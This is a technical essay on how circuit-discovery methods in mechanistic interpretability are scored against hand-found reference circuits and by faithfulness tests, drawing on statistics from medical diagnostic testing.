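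At least some of the heads do more general work, since the previous-token heads and two of the induction heads behave the same way on random tokens. The IOI circuit could still be right, but agreement about which heads the model uses on IOI prompts is not evidence that it has a separate mechanism for IOI.

### Mistakes that only one side makes

ACDC and the hand analysis gave different results for the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, even though they used the same kind of patch on the same kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues looked for large changes in either direction, whereas ACDC keeps an edge only if deleting it worsens the metric. Deleting a negative head improves the logit difference, so ACDC did not find these heads at any threshold with that metric. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds.

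Conmy and colleagues describe missing the negative heads as a limitation of every method they tested, since each one optimises a single metric. The hand-found circuit exposed the omission because the researchers who found it had interpreted their results differently. The negative heads and backup name movers make up 10 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, and missing them lowers ACDC's recall considerably. The comparison is therefore informative, because it can catch many of ACDC's errors.

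### Noise and bias in the reference

Conmy and colleagues say that the hand-found circuits they use as an answer key are unreliable. Syed and colleagues say that "human-found circuits are imperfect, increasing the noise in this measurement". Both remarks concern noise rather than the bias that shared assumptions would cause, and noise and bias push the scores in different directions.

Noise means mistakes in the reference that are unrelated to how the algorithm works, such as Wang and colleagues' arbitrary 2% cut-off for backup name movers. These mistakes lower every algorithm's score, even a perfect one's, so a good algorithm is probably better than its score indicates. Averaging over many reference circuits would reduce the problem.

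A reference is biased when its mistakes line up with the algorithm's. An algorithm that patches then scores too high, while a method that avoids the mistake scores too low, because the correct parts it finds beyond the reference count as false positives. Averaging over ten more circuits found by patching on matched templates would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Researchers who admit that their references are noisy have therefore not dealt with bias, and if they conclude that their scores are conservative, those scores may in fact be too high.

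Syed and colleagues found, to their surprise, that EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the three tasks, which bears on how strong the bias is. If the references simply recorded what patching returns, ACDC should match them better, because it performs the patching while EAP only roughly estimates its effect. The obvious reading is that the references are not mere records of patching.

EAP may agree better with the hand analysis than ACDC does partly because its method is more similar. Wang and colleagues measured each path with the rest of the model in place, and EAP also scores each edge with the rest of the model in place, while ACDC tests an edge only after deleting many others. The AUCs alone do not show whether this similarity explains the better agreement.

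### What would count as independent agreement

Measurement theorists call agreement between independent methods convergent validity. Mechanistic Validity applies the idea to circuits and requires the methods to differ in the assumptions that determine which components get selected. By this standard, two methods that both use patching are not independent.

The framework describes two ways in which agreement can mislead. In "shared-bias convergence", two methods agree because they make the same assumption. In "pipeline convergence", one method uses the other's output. The ACDC tests on the IOI, docstring and greater-than tasks risk shared-bias convergence. Khadka's recovery of the gendered-pronoun circuit comes close to pipeline convergence, since the researchers who found that circuit had started from ACDC's output.

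The case study rates the IOI circuit's convergent validity as "Partial". Wang and colleagues found the circuit mainly by intervening on activations and tested it the same way, which the case study calls confirmation, not corroboration. Their analysis of the weights supports some of the heads' roles, but nobody has reported a systematic comparison between the heads that patching selects and those that weights alone would select. The case study puts the overlap at about 0.61 (shared heads divided by all heads that either method selects), but it labels the figure an estimate. Since the figure is not a measurement, it should not count as evidence.

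The case study also contains at least one error. It says that the link from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads was inferred from the order of the layers, but Wang and colleagues had patched that path directly. The "Partial" rating does not depend on this point and is hard to dispute. If anything, it is generous for the ACDC tests, because it is based on a weight analysis that ACDC's search did not use.

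### A shared method can still be right

The IOI circuit may still be right, because two searches that rest on the same assumption will agree whether the assumption is true or false. Patching does recover the right answer in some cases where researchers know it. When Conmy and colleagues patched with zeros in the two Tracr models, ACDC recovered both circuits exactly at every threshold above zero, and Bhaskar and colleagues' method did the same. Those models are tiny and their weights come from a compiler, so this is only modest support for patching in GPT-2 small.

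The argument also applies only to agreement. It doesn't weaken evidence that did not come from patching, such as the name movers' copying weights. It removes agreement as a reason for confidence in the IOI circuit, but a reader who trusted the circuit on other grounds can still trust it.

Someone could also avoid the problem by defining "the IOI circuit" as whatever patching with ABC prompts returns. There could then be no shared error, because the circuit would be nothing more than the procedure's output. Mechanistic Validity calls this position operationalism and rejects it in favour of the view that circuits are real structures which imperfect instruments detect. Researchers want circuits to explain how a model works and to predict what it will do on new prompts, and a circuit defined by one procedure on one set of prompts gives them no grounds for either.

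## The view that circuits should be scored by faithfulness instead

If the reference circuit may be wrong, researchers can instead test an algorithm's circuit for faithfulness by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues ran this test on their own IOI circuit. The test doesn't require a reference circuit, so it also works on tasks that nobody has analysed by hand, and researchers can run it on the reference circuit itself.

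### The case against overlap

Hanna and colleagues argued for this change in 2024. In their test, each component receives the signal from the current run along edges in the circuit, and the signal from the counterfactual prompt along all other edges. They measure how well the model still does the task and rescale the result:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on the task prompts, and b′ is the full model's performance on the counterfactual prompts. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on the counterfactual prompts. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues make the counterfactual by changing the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so b′ is close to 0. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and the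 circuit's is 2.8, the faithfulness is about 0.8.

They used the test to compare EAP with a new variant, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). EAP can give an important edge a score of zero if the gradient is flat at the task prompt. EAP-IG avoids this by averaging the gradient over several points between the counterfactual input and the task input. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and on some tasks far more so. Yet both methods' circuits shared many nodes with the reference circuits, so measuring overlap alone would have missed the difference.

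EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement did not work at all until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the other methods ranked highly. An overlap score counts that edge the same as any other, so a circuit could match 999 of 1,000 reference edges and still fail because it lacked this one.

Hanna and colleagues also tested how overlap relates to faithfulness across tasks. For each of nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the others. Overlap, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of parts in either, correlated strongly with faithfulness on the other task, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges.

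Overlap in the middle of the range was a poor guide to how faithful one task's circuit would be on another task. The circuits for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") and for naming a category ("diamonds, and other") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both scores.

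This experiment compared circuits for different tasks, not an algorithm's circuit with a reference for the same task, so it does not show how often a high AUC goes with a circuit that fails. But ACDC's greater-than circuit, which includes 68 of the reference's 262 edges, has the kind of moderate overlap that Hanna and colleagues found hard to interpret.

They questioned the hand-found circuits themselves when they discussed completeness. Faithfulness does not show that a circuit includes every part the model uses. Overlap with a complete hand-found circuit could in principle show this, but they rejected the idea because "manually-found 'ground-truth' circuits may be unreliable".

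### How MIB scores circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) bases a public leaderboard on faithfulness. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues included the two question-answering tasks because nobody had studied them closely, so there was no reference circuit to compare with.

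Their faithfulness formula is equivalent to Hanna and colleagues', because a model with every edge ablated to its counterfactual value behaves as it does on the counterfactual prompt. They compute it for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so that the choice of threshold does not decide the result. Then they summarise the curve in two ways:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, or the average faithfulness across sizes. Higher is better.
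- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, or the average distance from the full model's behaviour. Zero is best.

Suppose a method's circuits recover none of the model's performance until they contain half of the edges, and then improve steadily up to the full model. The method's CPR is 0.25 and its CMD is 0.75. Random circuits also got a CMD of 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small, while the best methods got 0.02 or 0.03.

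CPR and CMD can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit without the negative name movers may prefer the right name more strongly than the whole model does, which CPR counts as a gain and CMD as an error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2, so its circuits' preference for the right name was on average about three times the model's. Such circuits describe the model poorly, which is why Mueller and colleagues suggest CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to individual answers, scoring a circuit against the model's own choice among a fixed set of candidates, even when that choice is wrong.

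### Ablation is still part of the test

Scoring circuits by faithfulness instead of against a hand-found circuit removes one kind of shared error. In the earlier OR-gate example, the reference and EAP's circuit could match perfectly while both lacked the two heads. A faithfulness test would catch this, because it ablates both heads together and the output collapses. But it would still give a score of 1 to a circuit with only one of the two heads, even though that circuit leaves out a part the model uses.

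Scoring circuits by faithfulness doesn't remove errors caused by the ablation. For example, part of GPT-2 small predicts that a name should come next in an IOI sentence. This part can keep working under resample ablation if the replacement activations come from sentences where a name is also due, so a circuit that omits it can still score 1. The faithfulness test then shares the algorithm's mistake, as the hand-found circuit did before.

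Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual defines the task "to a large extent". If it swaps in a random name, for example, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name. They also ran EAP with three kinds of replacement value and always tested the circuits with counterfactual values, so their results show what happens when the search and the test use the same ablation. Finally, they trained a small model to do IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, which let them compute an AUC against the true circuit.

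| Replacement value in EAP's search | CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUC on the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Optimal (a learned constant) | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual values score about ten times better on the faithfulness test but slightly worse on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual searches to do better on the faithfulness test because the search then "more closely resembles the evaluation setting". They add that counterfactual values isolate the difference between the paired prompts more precisely, which is a real advantage if researchers want to explain that difference.

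The two columns come from different models, and a gap of 0.05 in AUC on one small model is weak evidence that mean values are better. Counterfactual patching can also find known circuits well. Another version of EAP-IG used it and had the highest AUC, 0.81. Exact patching of every edge is more worrying. It had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but an AUC of 0.28 on the known circuit in the other model, where random scores got 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it ran on fewer examples and tested each edge separately. Whatever the reason, a nearly perfect faithfulness score in one model did not mean that it could find the right circuit in another.

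The 2025 shared task did not change this part of the scoring. Three teams submitted eight methods, and Arad and colleagues evaluated all of them with counterfactual ablation. Several teams improved on the baselines, for example by averaging the scores of different EAP variants or by discarding edges whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts. Their methods were better at reproducing the model's output under one kind of ablation, which is what the leaderboard measures.

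### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues reported 87% faithfulness for the IOI circuit, using mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with other reasonable ablation choices.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from single ABC prompts instead of a mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
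| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Use more ABC prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Test BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher |

The last change, to the order of averaging and dividing, can alter the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's average by the model's average, which gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages instead gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%.

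Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads at particular positions, so the test closest to their claim ablates edges and distinguishes between positions. On that test, the median score is well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues say that scores like this would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that ablating whole components can make a circuit look more faithful than it is, because the components may use connections that the search never identified. On IOI, though, the test on edges gave the higher scores, so a stricter-looking test doesn't necessarily lower the score.

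The average also hides large differences between prompts, because a circuit that far overshoots the model's logit difference on some prompts and falls far short on others can still average close to 100%. In Miller and colleagues' measurements, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts gave scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The extreme scores probably come from prompts where the model's own logit difference is near zero, since the formula divides by it. That is less likely to explain the spread in the middle half.

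Hanna and colleagues had expected mean ablation and patching to give similar results. Miller and colleagues found otherwise for the IOI circuit, at least when the test ablates whole heads. Miller and colleagues also concluded from their work on compiled models that the choice of ablation partly determines which circuit is correct.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A faithfulness score could vary with the test and still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They compare two circuits of the same size and ask whether the more faithful one also gives the model's answers more often on new prompts. Their main faithfulness score F is the negative of the average KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, so higher is better. They call their measure of agreement Q:

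Q(S) = average over test prompts x of [ (1/|Iₓ|) · Σᵢ 1{ŷ_S(x, i) = ŷ_M(x, i)} ]

Iₓ is the set of positions in prompt x that they score, ŷ_M is the intact model's answer there, and ŷ_S is the answer of circuit S with everything else resample-ablated. The term 1{…} is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Q is the share of answers on which circuit and model agree, including answers the model gets wrong. For Greater-than, Q is instead the share of predicted years that are valid.

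A pair of circuits, B and W, is misranked when B agrees with the model more often (Q(B) > Q(W)) but W gets the better faithfulness score (F(W) > F(B)). Geng and colleagues computed F on 100 prompts and Q on 100 others.

They ran four search methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP) 30 times each on IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym completion, and compared the circuits that each method found for the same task. Edge-SP learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. The table gives the share of pairs that KL faithfulness misranked and, in brackets, the average loss in Q among those pairs, in percentage points.

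| Method | F with resample ablation | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

With resample ablation, the score picked the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The losses were small, averaging one or two points, or about one or two prompts in a test set of 100. Some reversals are unsurprising because F and Q measure different things. A tiny change in probabilities can flip the answer when two names are nearly tied, while a large change elsewhere may leave the answer unchanged. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this.

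Q always uses resample ablation, so a reversal in the mean or zero column shows that two kinds of ablation rank the circuits differently. It counts as a failure of mean or zero ablation only if we already trust resampling.

Geng and colleagues also made circuits without a search method by removing some edges from a reference circuit and adding the same number from outside it. Resample ablation misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of these circuits on the four tasks, and in 333 of the 2,879 reversals the higher-ranked circuit was worse by at least 5 points. A worse circuit, occasionally a much worse one, can therefore score higher even when no algorithm has optimised for faithfulness.

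They attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. The circuit's remaining components still take inputs from the ablated parts, so during the test they receive inputs they would not get in the intact model. A circuit may score well because it handles those inputs well.

To test this, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that the score ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and whose gap in Q was at least 0.5 points. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the ablated connections, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some combination corrected the ranking on both sets. For 60 pairs, only about 5% of the possible restorations was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

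With fifty attempts, a restoration could succeed by chance, although it also had to work on prompts not used in the search. The result shows that ablating the rest of the model contributed to these particular mistakes. It does not provide a better score, because the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not compute itself, as Geng and colleagues point out.

### Judging the reference circuits by the same standard

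Q can also be used to score the hand-found circuits. The IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99% of answers and the acronym circuit on 87.67%, while the greater-than circuit gave a valid year 99.67% of the time. The docstring circuit agreed with the model on only 34%. Three of the four search methods found docstring circuits of the same size with slightly higher average agreement, up to 37.19%.

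Docstring is also the language task on which ACDC had its best AUC, 0.982. The reference circuit in that test was larger than the one Geng and colleagues used, but it too performed badly on its own. ACDC therefore got an almost perfect overlap score for matching a circuit that does not do the task well. Overlap cannot reveal this problem, which is a strong argument for measuring faithfulness as well.

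But a high Q doesn't show that the IOI circuit is right. Computing Q involves resample-ablating everything outside the circuit, so it relies on the same ablation assumption as ACDC and most of the hand analysis. Geng and colleagues say that a circuit can match the model's outputs without containing the actual mechanism. Their results on ten small models, whose circuits researchers had specified in advance, illustrate this. The known circuits had a Q of 97.33% to 100%, but EAP-IG's circuits of the same size averaged higher in nine of the models and tied in the other. The differences are at most 2.5 points, and the circuits may overlap heavily, but someone choosing by Q would have rejected the known circuit in almost every model.

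### Reporting both scores

One response is to report overlap and faithfulness together. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe a software library built for this, CircuitKIT, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit. They also tested each circuit twice, once by patching the rest of the model with counterfactual values and once by setting the rest to zero.

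| Method | Published heads found (of 15) | Faithfulness, counterfactual patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.208 | 0.039 |

EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that uses the model's own behaviour to choose the points at which it takes gradients. The three EAP methods score almost the same on overlap and exactly the same on the patching test, which uses the kind of intervention that all three approximate. Under zero ablation, their scores range from 0.883 down to 0.217, and EAP-GP scores lowest even though it finds the most published heads.

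CD-T shows the opposite pattern. It splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model, without counterfactual prompts. Its circuit passed both tests, but none of its top 15 components is among the published heads. Seth and colleagues conclude that telling the published circuit apart from a different one that works equally well requires measuring both overlap and faithfulness.

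CD-T's result does not prove that there is a second IOI mechanism. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left out of their circuit by design, so at most three could match a published head. The overlap column covers only the top 15 components, while the faithfulness tests use the whole circuit, which had 46 components in a sample EAP-IG run. CD-T's full circuit may therefore include some of the published heads. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor result to forcing a method that chooses its own number of edges into a fixed number of components. The whole table comes from one model and one random seed.

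Still, the table supports their case for reporting several numbers, because EAP-GP ties for first under patching but ranks fifth out of six under zero ablation.

### Circuits certified over a range of values

Another response is to stop relying on one replacement value. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a patching-robust circuit as one whose output stays within a fixed tolerance δ of the full model's for every value that the ablated parts could take over a continuous region of inputs:

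‖f_C(x | rest = α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every reachable α

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit, and α is a set of activations for everything outside the circuit. Checking samples of α cannot prove the bound, because α can take infinitely many values. Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed the network's activations into the copy's ablated parts, and give the combined network to a verifier. A verifier is a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output. Their search starts from the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier can still prove the bound without it.

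They compared these certified circuits with circuits that the same search found using ordinary zero or mean ablation on four image datasets. The ordinary circuits stayed within tolerance over the whole range in only 33% to 63% of cases, while the certified circuits did so in every case and were about the same size. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the certified circuits averaged 17 components, compared with 20 for zero ablation and 19 for mean ablation. The guarantee also rules out circuits that pass only because of a lucky replacement value.

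Verification does not rule out every shared error. If a signal is constant over the chosen region of inputs, replacing it with any value in its range changes nothing, so the search can delete its edge and still pass verification, however much the network depends on that signal. The choice of region therefore plays the same role as the choice of counterfactual prompts.

Certification is also slow. Certifying a circuit for a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, took about 90 minutes on average, while the ordinary search took a fraction of a second. Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and they did not test the method on a language model.

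## What shared errors do to reported recall and precision

Researchers still test new algorithms by their overlap with hand-found circuits, not only by faithfulness. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which introduces a search method, reports the share of the IOI circuit's nodes that the method recovers. It calls that circuit a "reliable reference" and treats the match as a reason to trust the method on tasks where the correct circuit is unknown. Some arithmetic shows how much support a match gives when the reference contains mistakes.

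### Reported recall and true recall

For any edge in the model, let T mean that the edge truly belongs to the circuit, R that the reference lists it, and M that the method returns it. The method's true recall is P(M | T), the share of true edges that it returns, and its true precision is P(T | M). Nobody knows T for a trained language model, so researchers calculate P(M | R) and P(R | M) instead and call them recall and precision.

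Some of the reference's edges are right and some are wrong. Separating the two gives

P(M | R) = P(M | T, R) · P(T | R) + P(M | not T, R) · P(not T | R)

Now suppose that the two lists make their errors independently. Among the true edges, knowing that the reference lists one says nothing about whether the method returns it, and the same holds among the false edges. The formula then simplifies to

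P(M | R) = s · q + f · (1 − q)

Here s is the method's true recall, f is its true false-positive rate, and q is the reference's precision, P(T | R). Because f is tiny in a graph with so many edges, reported recall is roughly s × q, so wrong edges in the reference lower it. Similarly, reported precision is roughly the method's true precision times the reference's recall, so edges missing from the reference lower it.

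Suppose a model has 32,000 edges, 300 of which are truly in the circuit. The reference and the method each list 300 edges, 200 right and 100 wrong, so each has a true recall and precision of 67%. If their errors are independent, the method returns two-thirds of the reference's 200 right edges, or 133, and about 0.3% of its 100 wrong ones. Reported recall is then 0.667 × 0.667 + 0.003 × 0.333, or about 45%. Reported precision is the same because the lists are equally long.

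If the errors are not independent, the formula needs another term:

P(M | R) = s · q + f · (1 − q) + [π · c₁ + (1 − π) · c₀] / r

In this term, π is the share of all edges that are in the true circuit and r is the share that the reference lists, both 300/32,000 in the example. The covariance c₁ is P(M, R | T) − P(M | T) · P(R | T), which is positive when the method tends to find the same true edges as the reference. The covariance c₀ is the same quantity for false edges. When the method and the reference list identical edges, c₁ is 0.222 and c₀ is 0.0031. But c₀ adds more to reported recall, 33 percentage points compared with 22 for c₁, because there are 106 false edges for every reference edge.

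In every row below, the method has the same true recall and precision, 67%.

| Relation between the two lists | Right edges shared | Wrong edges shared | Reported recall and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 100 | 0 | 33% |
| Independent errors | 133 | 0 or 1 | 45% |
| Same right edges, unrelated wrong ones | 200 | 0 or 1 | 67% |
| Unrelated right edges, same wrong ones | 133 | 100 | 78% |
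| Identical lists | 200 | 100 | 100% |

Noise in the reference lowers the score below the true value, while shared error raises it, possibly far above the true value. The two effects can cancel out, as in the third row, where the score happens to be correct.

The score alone does not show which effect is at work. Suppose researchers somehow knew that exactly 200 of the reference's 300 edges were right and that the reference missed 100 others. If a method with 300 edges scored 67%, its true recall could still be anything from 33% to 100%. At the low end, it shares all 100 wrong edges and only 100 right ones with the reference, and its other 100 edges are wrong. At the high end, it has found the whole circuit, including the 100 edges that the reference missed. If the method scored 100%, its true recall would be known, but only because it would equal the reference's.

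### The same problem in medical testing

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because doctors often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that makes mistakes. They call the older test the reference standard, and their term for recall is sensitivity. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) describe earlier work showing that researchers who ignore the older test's false positives will overestimate how often the new test misses the disease. Their example is a computer program for diagnosing lung disease, which looked worse than it was because researchers had taken the physician's diagnosis as correct.

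Dependence can have the opposite effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test catches only half of sick people but never gives a false positive. A new test that truly catches 80% of sick people scores 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's, as the formula predicts for q = 1. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among sick people, the new test scores 96%.

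Statisticians call this conditional dependence, because the test results remain related even among people who all have the disease. It can arise without a shared mistake. A severe infection is easier for every test to detect, and an edge with a large effect is probably easier for every search method to find. Two methods with nothing in common could therefore agree more often than independence predicts.

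Research on dental X-rays shows that a shared assumption can cause much larger errors. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the correct answers came from people reading the same image as the AI system, or the reviewers could not tell where they came from. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the lesions found under a microscope. Neither the reader nor the AI system can easily find what the image doesn't show, much as patching on matched prompts misses whatever stays the same in both prompts. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people reading the same image, but 47.9% against three-dimensional scans read without knowledge of its results. Alkhattab and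 Bokhary present this pair only as an illustration, and add that a system's true sensitivity could also be higher than reported, depending on how its errors relate to the reader's.

Incorporation bias is the more extreme case, in which the new test's result helps determine the reference. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this leads researchers to overestimate both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears). Researchers run this risk if they score ACDC against the gendered-pronoun circuit, which began as ACDC output.

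In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, tells manufacturers without a trustworthy reference standard to do the usual calculation but call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". It warns that "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." By this standard, most published recall figures for circuit discovery are positive percent agreement. A hand-found circuit could arguably serve as a reference standard, which only has to be the best method available. But the FDA also tells manufacturers to consult it when a reference standard is known to be wrong in more than a negligible share of cases, and the researchers who use hand-found circuits suspect that these are.

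The guidance also rejects re-examining only the cases where the two tests disagree. In the fourth row of the table, the method and the reference share 133 right edges and all 100 wrong ones, and each has 67 right edges that the other lacks. Even a flawless check of these disagreements would add the method's 67 extra edges to the reference, which would then contain every edge the method returned. The method's reported precision would rise from 78% to 100%, although a third of its edges are wrong. The FDA says that an unbiased estimate also requires checking at least some of the cases where the tests agree. In this example, checking 30 randomly chosen shared edges would reveal about 13 wrong ones.

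### What a third method would add

Medical statisticians can sometimes use latent class models to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without knowing who is ill. These models treat the true state as an unobserved variable and estimate the error rates that best fit the results. Hui and Walter pointed out that two tests on one population give four possible combinations of results, and so three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: the share of people who are ill and two error rates for each test. Three tests give seven frequencies and seven unknowns, which is just enough if the errors are independent.

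Suppose a third search method also lists 300 edges, 200 of them correct, and that the three lists err independently. Any two lists then share about 133 edges, and all three share about 89. Nearly every edge that two independent lists share is correct, so the edges shared by the reference and the third list are a fair sample of the true circuit. The original method finds 89 of those 133, or 67%, which is its true recall.

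The calculation fails if the original method and the reference share their errors. Suppose their lists are identical and only the third is independent. The method then returns every edge that appears in both the reference and the third list, so its estimated recall is 100%. The latent class model would fit the data exactly with a perfect method, a perfect reference, and a recall of 45% for the third method. Adding an independent method and assuming that all three are independent can therefore make the independent one look worst.

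Allowing for dependence means estimating more unknowns. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that a model with two covariances for each pair of three tests has too many parameters for the eight possible combinations of results. It has 13 unknowns, but the combinations give only seven independent frequencies. Even if the third test were known to be independent of the other two, nine unknowns would remain. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), standard methods need at least four tests when the model includes dependence. The paper uses a Bayesian approach instead.

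Hui and Walter also offer a way to estimate error rates with only two tests, by applying both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. That gives six frequencies and six unknowns if each test has the same error rates in both populations. They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable when tests have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests hardly meet that description.

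For circuits, the two populations could be the edges into early layers and the edges into late layers. Researchers would have to assume that patching has the same error rate in both, and nothing in the circuit literature supports that assumption.

Medical statisticians disagree about how much harm comes from wrongly assuming that tests are independent. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring dependence generally causes little bias, even when an outside factor moderately affects both tests. The simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* showed bias, but treating an imperfect test as perfect was still much worse. The FDA is more cautious and recommends reporting results for a range of models, because different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different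 estimates. Its advice suits circuit discovery better, because methods that use the same prompts and the same kind of patching could be strongly dependent.

An independent list is useful even without a latent class model. If its errors are unrelated to those of the methods under test, each method's overlap with it is roughly s × q, where q is now the precision of the independent list. Since q is the same for every method, the scores rank the methods by true recall and give the right ratios between their recalls. In the example, a perfect method would share 200 of the third list's 300 edges and score 67%, while a copy of the reference would score 45%. Calculating true recall itself would require knowing q.

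### Rereading the greater-than result

ACDC's perfect precision and 26% recall on greater-than (68 of 262 edges) are correct only if the 68 and the 262 count edges the same way, and they appear to. Conmy and colleagues report a total of 32,000 edges, which GPT-2 small has only if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. Otherwise it has 11,611. The 262 reference edges also separate these inputs.

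The 235-edge version that Geng and colleagues use would give a recall of at most 29%. The versions seem to differ only in how they count edges. The two IOI references differ by 78 edges, exactly three for each of the circuit's 26 heads, and Conmy and colleagues' total for GPT-2 small exceeds Hanna and colleagues' by 432, or three for each of the model's 144 heads. Conmy and colleagues therefore probably count a link from each head's query, key and value to the head itself, while the others do not.

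The perfect precision suggests that the two lists are not independent. If their errors were independent, reported precision would be roughly the method's true precision times the reference's recall, so it could reach 100% only if the reference missed almost nothing. If the reference contained two-thirds of the true edges and ACDC returned only true edges, the chance that all 68 would be in the reference would be (2/3)⁶⁸, or about one in a trillion. If the reference contained 90%, the chance would be about 1 in 1,300. Like the earlier odds for this result, these are too extreme because the edges are not independent of each other.

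Yet Conmy and colleagues left most of the query connections out of this reference as a compromise. *Greaterthan official* in auto_circuit, a software library for circuit discovery, makes the same compromise and cites their code, so the omission also affects any scores that depend on that version.

A benign explanation for the agreement is that 68 edges are few enough to include only the strongest, which any careful search would find. If that is the only reason the lists agree, nearly all 68 are probably right. In the worked example, an edge that appears on two independent lists has a 99.8% chance of being right. If the lists are identical, the chance is 67%, the same as for any edge in the reference, so the method's agreement adds no evidence.

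### Why AUC flatters a method when true edges are rare

AUC depends on the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, which have very different denominators here. For greater-than, the reference contains 262 of the 32,923 edges, or 0.8%, so a false-positive rate of 1% amounts to 327 edges outside the reference. A method that returned those along with all 262 reference edges would have an AUC of about 0.99, yet only 44% of the edges in its circuit would be in the reference.

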